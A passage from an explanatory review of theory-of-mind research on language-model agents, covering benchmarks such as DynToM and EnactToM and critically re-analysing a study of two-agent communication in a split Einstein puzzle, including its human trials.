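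Ma and colleagues also called for a mutual theory of mind, in which people learn about the strengths, weaknesses and quirks of AI systems while the systems model people. The misunderstandings in Chai's 2014 robot experiment illustrate the need for this. The pilot could not test mutual theory of mind because it had no human partner. *Situated, Dynamic, and Subjective* (2026) describes mutual theory of mind as part of a wider shift among human-computer interaction researchers towards interactive and situated approaches.

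### Broader tests, and the complaints that remain

Benchmark designers were slow to follow the advice. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that story-based tests were still the norm, beliefs were the most studied mental state, and models were still treated as observers.

The complaint about coverage is now somewhat less justified. In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 8,000 items from 46 kinds of test and gave them to 22 models, including GPT-5.1. The models performed unevenly, with persistent weaknesses in particular areas, so a model's overall score can still hide what it is bad at.

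*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models follow mental states that change over time. Its benchmark, DynToM, has 78,100 questions about 1,100 sets of characters, each followed through five connected scenes. In one example, a hairdresser named Angela worries about a friend's job, and the model has to say how Angela's feelings change between two conversations. People averaged 77.7% on a sample of the questions, and GPT-4o, the best of ten models, scored 64.0% overall.

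The whole gap with human performance came from questions about how mental states change across scenes. On beliefs, GPT-4o scored 80.9% for a single scene, close to the human 83.8%, but only 44.5% for changes across scenes, where people scored 77.6%. It did better than people on emotions, intentions and actions in a single scene. However, another OpenAI model, GPT-4 Turbo, planned the characters' mental states and wrote the scenes. Human annotators checked them, but the correct answer is still whatever the plan specified, which may differ from what a reasonable reader would infer. The tested models also date from 2024 or earlier.

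*ToM-SSI* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and Bulling, 2025) uses images and text to test models on groups of up to four agents, instead of only pairs. The agents talk and move around, and some cooperate while others obstruct. Models were still severely limited, especially on the new kinds of task.

Contamination is a concern for any public benchmark, including the grid-world items that Ma and colleagues put online, because later models may have trained on it. Designers can keep some items private or generate new ones, but models may still use shortcuts to answer them. Chen and colleagues' survey includes one partial remedy, a benchmark called FANToM, which has several kinds of question about the same conversation. A model that has worked out who knows what should answer all of them correctly.

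### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A model can also predict what a partner will do and then fail to use the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a deeper criticism of existing tests than data leakage or shortcuts.

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) made the case in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, a position paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2025. They call predicting a partner's behaviour literal theory of mind, and adapting to it functional theory of mind. To measure the latter, they use regret, which is the reward a player misses by not responding in the best way:

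regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r*ₜ is the reward from the best response in round t, rₜ is the reward the player actually gets, and the sum runs over all rounds.

In one experiment, models played 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always made the same move. A win was worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. If the partner always plays Rock, the best response is always Paper, which earns 1 point per round. Regret is the difference between that best score and the player's score, so choosing at random, which averages 0, has a regret of 1 per round. The table compares each player's actual regret with the regret it would have had by acting on its own predictions.

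| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.048 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.050 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled, 32B) | 63.7% | 0.544 | 0.074 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.039 | 0.083 |

Llama-2 predicted the partner almost perfectly but played barely better than chance. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before it answers, played very well but predicted poorly. It also struggled in two of three games against partners that responded to its previous moves. A model can therefore be good at either prediction or adaptation without being good at the other, so a test of one can't replace a test of the other. The grid-world pilot consists entirely of questions, so it could measure only literal theory of mind.

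But a good score on adaptation doesn't require theory of mind in the psychologists' sense. The simple learning program in the table tracks past moves and rewards and has no representation of beliefs or intentions. Riemer and colleagues accept this because they define the ability by the problem it solves, not by how a system solves it. Their games are a clean test of whether a model can use what it has learned about a partner, but they provide little evidence about whether it attributes mental states to anyone.

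In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) came closer to the test Ma and colleagues had called for. They placed teams, mostly of two or three agents, in a simulated 3D home. Each agent has private information, can enter only some rooms and can send only a few messages. An agent might know which cabinet an object belongs on but be unable to reach it. The agents have to complete a physical task together and then answer questions about what their partners know. Juneja and colleagues first checked that agents could complete each task when they shared all the private information, so that failures would not simply reflect trouble moving around.

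On the harder half of the 300 tasks, seven models, including GPT-5.4, on average answered 45% of the belief questions correctly but completed only about 5% of the tasks in single attempts. None completed any task in all three attempts, but that stricter standard exaggerates the gap between answering belief questions and completing tasks.

The gap also depends on how the researchers chose the tasks. An AI system wrote them using earlier tasks as examples. Recent models had failed 90% of the examples used for the harder half and 80% of those used for the standard half. On the standard half, the two Gemini models completed 42.5% and 39.2% of the tasks in single attempts but answered only 27.5% of the belief questions. These results show that current tests of belief are a poor guide to cooperation, but not that models generally know more about their partners than they can use. Models newer than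 those in the study may do better.

Interactive tests can have shortcuts too. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed their checks on the private information, success rose from 26.7% to 43.5% because some agents received hints about how to coordinate and followed them. The researchers also examined 40 failures that occurred with the checks in place and attributed 37 to poor coordination over who knew what. In one, an agent knew which cabinet its partners needed but told them only after they had put the object on the wrong one and used up their messages.

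## Do language-model agents work better together when they can ask and tell?

The 2023 plan study recommended that agents tell partners what those partners don't know and ask about what they don't know themselves, but its models could not do either. In *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry*, Peng, Ma and colleagues from Chai's group gave pairs of language-model agents a puzzle in which they could share information and ask for it. The group presented the work at a workshop in 2025 and revised it in 2026.

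### A puzzle split between two players

The game adapts Einstein Puzzles, in which a solver works out an arrangement from a list of clues. Two players sit on opposite sides of a table with a bin at each corner. Each player can reach the two bins on their own side, the area in front of them and a shared area in the middle. The objects start in front of the players, and each object belongs in one of the bins.

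One clue gives the bin of a single object. Every other clue places two objects in the same bin, row (the two bins on one player's side), column (bins facing each other across the table) or diagonal. Together the clues allow exactly one arrangement. The researchers divided the clues between the players so that, as in MindCraft, each player lacked both knowledge and abilities that the other had.

A small example has three objects. Player 1 reaches the top bins and Player 2 the bottom ones. A bear belongs top left, a cup bottom left and a car bottom right. The bear and the cup start in front of Player 1, and the car in front of Player 2. Player 1 knows that the bear goes top left and that the cup and car share a row, which leaves four possible arrangements. Player 2 knows only that the bear and cup share a column, which leaves 16. They could play as follows:

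1. Player 1 puts the bear in the top-left bin. The game accepts only correct placements, so Player 2 now knows where the bear belongs and infers that the cup goes bottom left.
2. Player 2 asks about the car.
3. Player 1 shares the clue that the cup and car are in the same row.
4. Player 2 infers that the car goes bottom right and puts it there.
5. Player 1 can now infer that the cup goes bottom left, and moves it to the common area.
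6. Player 2 puts the cup in its bin.

Every placement, question and message uses up a turn, and the aim is to finish in as few turns as possible.

### Four conditions and a verifier

Peng and colleagues compared four sets of permitted actions:

- In the two-way condition, agents can share clues and ask about objects whenever they like.
- In the provide-only condition, they can share clues but not ask.
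- In the seek-only condition, they can ask, and can share a clue only in answer to a question.
- In the silent condition, they can only move objects or pass.

The researchers fine-tuned, or further trained, three open models on examples from 1,000 solved games, or about 10,000 individual moves. The models were Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters each, and Qwen2.5, with 7 billion. A search program produced the examples, working from each player's limited knowledge.

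Some versions also learned to write out their reasoning before each move (chain of thought). GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for the training examples after seeing the move that the search program had chosen, and explained the move as if it were the player. In the tests, two copies of the same model played 300 new games with four to six objects and a limit of 30 moves.

The researchers also tested a verifier, a program that checks moves before the agent makes them. The model proposed four candidate moves, and the verifier picked the first valid one. It rejected moves that broke the game's physical rules, messages that repeated known information, and placements that contradicted what the known clues implied. In the example, once Player 1 has answered the question about the car, the verifier could combine the clues and reject placing the car in the bottom-left bin.

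The verifier needs no training, but it does some of the deduction for the model. For Llama 3.1 with chain of thought and two-way communication, checking only the physical rules raised success from 58.7% to 65.7%, and checking only the messages raised it to 65.0%. The full verifier raised it to 89.3%. Most of the gain therefore depended on logic written for this puzzle. The researchers acknowledge that another domain would need its own algorithms.

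### Success with and without messages

The table gives the percentage of games each pair completed, first without the verifier and then with it.

| Model | Two-way | Provide only | Seek only | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 13.7 → 32.3 | 9.3 → 27.0 | 17.7 → 37.3 | 81.3 → 97.7 |
| Llama 3.1 | 27.3 → 53.0 | 26.0 → 40.3 | 33.7 → 52.0 | 84.7 → 94.3 |
| Qwen2.5 | 27.0 → 47.0 | 8.0 → 24.7 | 14.0 → 24.3 | 34.7 → 61.3 |
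| Llama 3, chain of thought | 29.7 → 70.0 | 26.0 → 56.0 | 52.3 → 82.3 | 33.3 → 73.0 |
| Llama 3.1, chain of thought | 58.7 → 89.3 | 37.0 → 65.3 | 56.7 → 82.7 | 38.3 → 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5, chain of thought | 44.7 → 81.0 | 17.0 → 38.0 | 39.3 → 76.7 | 39.7 → 65.3 |

Two-way communication gave the highest success rate only for Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 with chain of thought, although Peng and colleagues write that it consistently does so. Llama 3 with chain of thought did better when it could only ask. Without chain of thought, all three models did best when they did not communicate, and a pair that did not communicate had the highest score of all, 97.7%.

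The claim for two-way communication therefore holds only within a particular model and reasoning setting. When each condition uses its best version of Llama 3.1, no communication outperforms two-way communication, 94.3% to 89.3%. Even with chain of thought, Llama 3.1 without the verifier did only two points better with two-way communication than with asking alone, well within the margin of error.

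The silent pairs still did better on larger games. With seven or eight objects, more than in any model's training games, silent Llama 3.1 pairs without chain of thought completed 72.5% of games without the verifier and 89.0% with it. Llama 3.1 pairs with two-way communication and chain of thought completed 31.0% and 76.0%.

### Why silence works in this game

Guessing is cheap because the game rejects wrong placements and lets the player try again. Suppose Player 1 has an object that is equally likely to belong in any of the four bins. Player 1 tries the two nearest bins and, if both fail, moves the object to the middle, where Player 2 tries the other two. Depending on the right bin, this takes one, two, four or five moves, so the average is

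(1 + 2 + 4 + 5) / 4 = 3 moves per object.

Five objects take about 15 moves, plus any turns on which a player has nothing to do, so two players who ignored every clue would usually finish within 30 moves. The silent Llama 3.1 pairs averaged about 18 moves per game without the verifier, no better than players who ignored every clue, and about 14 with it. Their training also encouraged this strategy, because the researchers included examples in which players try several bins.

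Messages use up turns. In the three-object example, Player 2 could guess where the car goes instead of asking. A correct guess finishes the game in four moves, and a wrong one in six, the same number as with messages. In the experiment with the verifier, two-way pairs also took longer on average, at about 16 moves per game, two more than silent pairs.

The study's own efficiency measure suggests the reverse, with silent pairs taking 1.68 times the optimal number of steps and two-way pairs 1.52 times. But the optimum seems to differ between the conditions. In the search program's best solutions for silent players, every guess is right the first time, which is a much harder standard to match.

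Peng and colleagues conclude that silent agents succeed without truly learning the rules and that this poses severe safety risks. The paper's error counts do not show that silent agents understood the rules less well. Without the verifier, silent agents misapplied what they knew in 29.8% of their placements, and two-way agents did so in 38.2%. With the verifier, the figures were 20.7% and 19.6%. The comparison is imperfect because an agent that has received more clues has more chances to misapply one.

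### Partners with different abilities

The researchers also paired agents that communicated in different ways. All used Llama 3.1 with the verifier, and all except the silent agent used chain of thought. The last two columns show how each type of agent did when paired with another of the same type.

| Pair | Mixed pair | Two of the first | Two of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way and provide-only | 67.3% | 89.3% | 65.3% |
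| Two-way and seek-only | 78.7% | 89.3% | 82.7% |
| Two-way and silent | 78.7% | 89.3% | 94.3% |
| Provide-only and seek-only | 41.0% | 65.3% | 82.7% |

Peng and colleagues report a consistent drop in performance when agents' abilities don't match. Every mixed pair did worse than the better of its two matched pairs, but a two-way agent paired with a provide-only agent did about as well as two provide-only agents.

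The 41.0% result arose because a seek-only agent may share a clue only when its partner asks, and a provide-only agent can't ask. The seek-only agent therefore never shares what it knows, and its partner has to guess. No amount of insight into the partner's mind would change this. Information also flowed only one way in the pair with a silent agent, but that pair did nearly twice as well, probably because the silent agent was so good at guessing.

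### Playing with people

For the revised study, the researchers recruited 32 people online to play with the agents and analysed the games of 30. Each person played 12 games in random order, one with each of the four agents at each of three sizes, for a total of 360 games across the 30 people. The participants did not know that the agents differed. They could always ask and share, and the agents used the verifier.

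People completed 92.2% of their games with the two-way agent and 91.1% with the silent one, a difference of one game in 90. The number of steps was also similar. However, games with the two-way agent averaged 1.92 rejected placements, compared with 3.64 with the silent one, and people found silent agents more confusing.

The earlier version of the study had 12 students, who each played nine games with a single agent, so three people judged each type. They completed every game, but those with the silent agent took 1.86 times the optimal number of steps, compared with 1.39 for those with the two-way agent. The larger study is much better designed, since each person played with all four agents, and it does not support the earlier conclusion that people need far more time with a silent agent.

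The abstract also mentions lower trust in silent agents. The questionnaire covered whether the agent gave useful information, used the player's information or behaved confusingly, but not whether players trusted it. Some students counted a silent agent's placements as useful information. This is reasonable, because a successful placement shows where an object belongs, as with the bear in the example.

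The rejected placements are the best evidence for communication. In this game, a wrong placement only wastes a turn. But a robot that puts medicine in the wrong drawer may not get a second attempt, so an agent that asks first would have an advantage. The researchers note that their verifier assumes mistakes can be undone.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) also found that performance and understanding don't always improve together. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, they had people prepare burgers with a language-model agent in real time. Giving the agent a theory-of-mind module made no significant difference to the team's performance, but people understood the agent better and felt better understood. Two-way communication lowered performance, and most participants thought it added to their burden. A turn-based puzzle doesn't reveal this drawback, because nothing changes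 while the player types.

### What the messages show about theory of mind

The Einstein Puzzles study never measures what an agent believes about its partner. It includes no belief questions, and an agent can win without forming any such belief. The messages provide some indirect evidence. In the two-way condition without the verifier, 59.9% of the clues agents shared were ones they or their partners had already shared, compared with 79.4% in the provide-only condition.

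Juneja and colleagues expect an agent that can't act on its partner's knowledge to fail in several ways, including telling others what they already know. The failure here may be more basic, because the full history of the game was in the prompt and an agent could avoid repeating a clue by checking whether it was already there. An agent may also have repeated itself because it had nothing better to do, although it could have passed. The redundancy therefore suggests that the agents tracked their partner's knowledge poorly, but it doesn't show whether they lacked a model of the partner or had one but didn't use it.

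The error counts also imply that the two-way agents shared about five clues per game but asked only about one question every two games, so their advantage over provide-only agents is unlikely to come mainly from asking. They more likely did better because they repeated themselves less. Provide-only agents shared about ten clues per game and spent a third of their turns on repetition.

When agents could share clues only in response to questions, only 0.9% of the clues they shared were redundant. Peng and colleagues conclude that asking is more efficient than telling, but they also found that their search program's shortest solutions often relied on unprompted sharing. This makes sense because a question and its answer take two turns, while an unprompted clue takes one. Telling saves a turn only if the speaker can judge what the listener needs, and the fine-tuned models were bad at this. Asking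 avoids the problem because the listener says what it needs.

A better test would compare each agent's picture of the world with its partner's as they talk. *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (Dongre and Hakkani-Tür, 2026) takes up this question for agents that act in a shared environment. In Einstein Puzzles, researchers could pause the game and ask each agent which clues its partner has, much as researchers did with people in MindCraft. This would show whether an agent that repeats a clue thinks its partner lacks it.

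### Larger models and newer work

The fine-tuned models are all small, date from 2024, and were trained on 1,000 solved games, so their results don't show how often a current frontier agent would repeat itself or ask a useful question. The only larger model in the study, a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, played without fine-tuning and needed extra guidance in its prompt to understand the game. It completed 51.0% of games with two-way communication and 80.0% with the verifier. A model that reasons better would probably make fewer mistakes with the clues and gain less from the verifier. Guessing should still succeed and blocked channels should still fail with newer models, because these results come from the rules of the game.

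Besides being redundant, agents can share too little information, as tests of other models show. In *AsymPuzl* (2025), two agents with different information solve a puzzle together. Most did not share everything they knew by default, though they could have, and poorly designed feedback made some results worse. Juneja and colleagues also found that newer agents withheld information their partners needed.

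Chai's group has continued to work on collaborating agents. In *CV Run Peng*, Peng lists a 2025 manuscript, *CommonGrid*, on training language-model agents with a situated theory of mind to collaborate better. The entry gives no results. Peng is also building a dataset that simulates agents living with people and assisting them over several months. An agent in that setting would have to track what a person knows for far longer than 30 moves.
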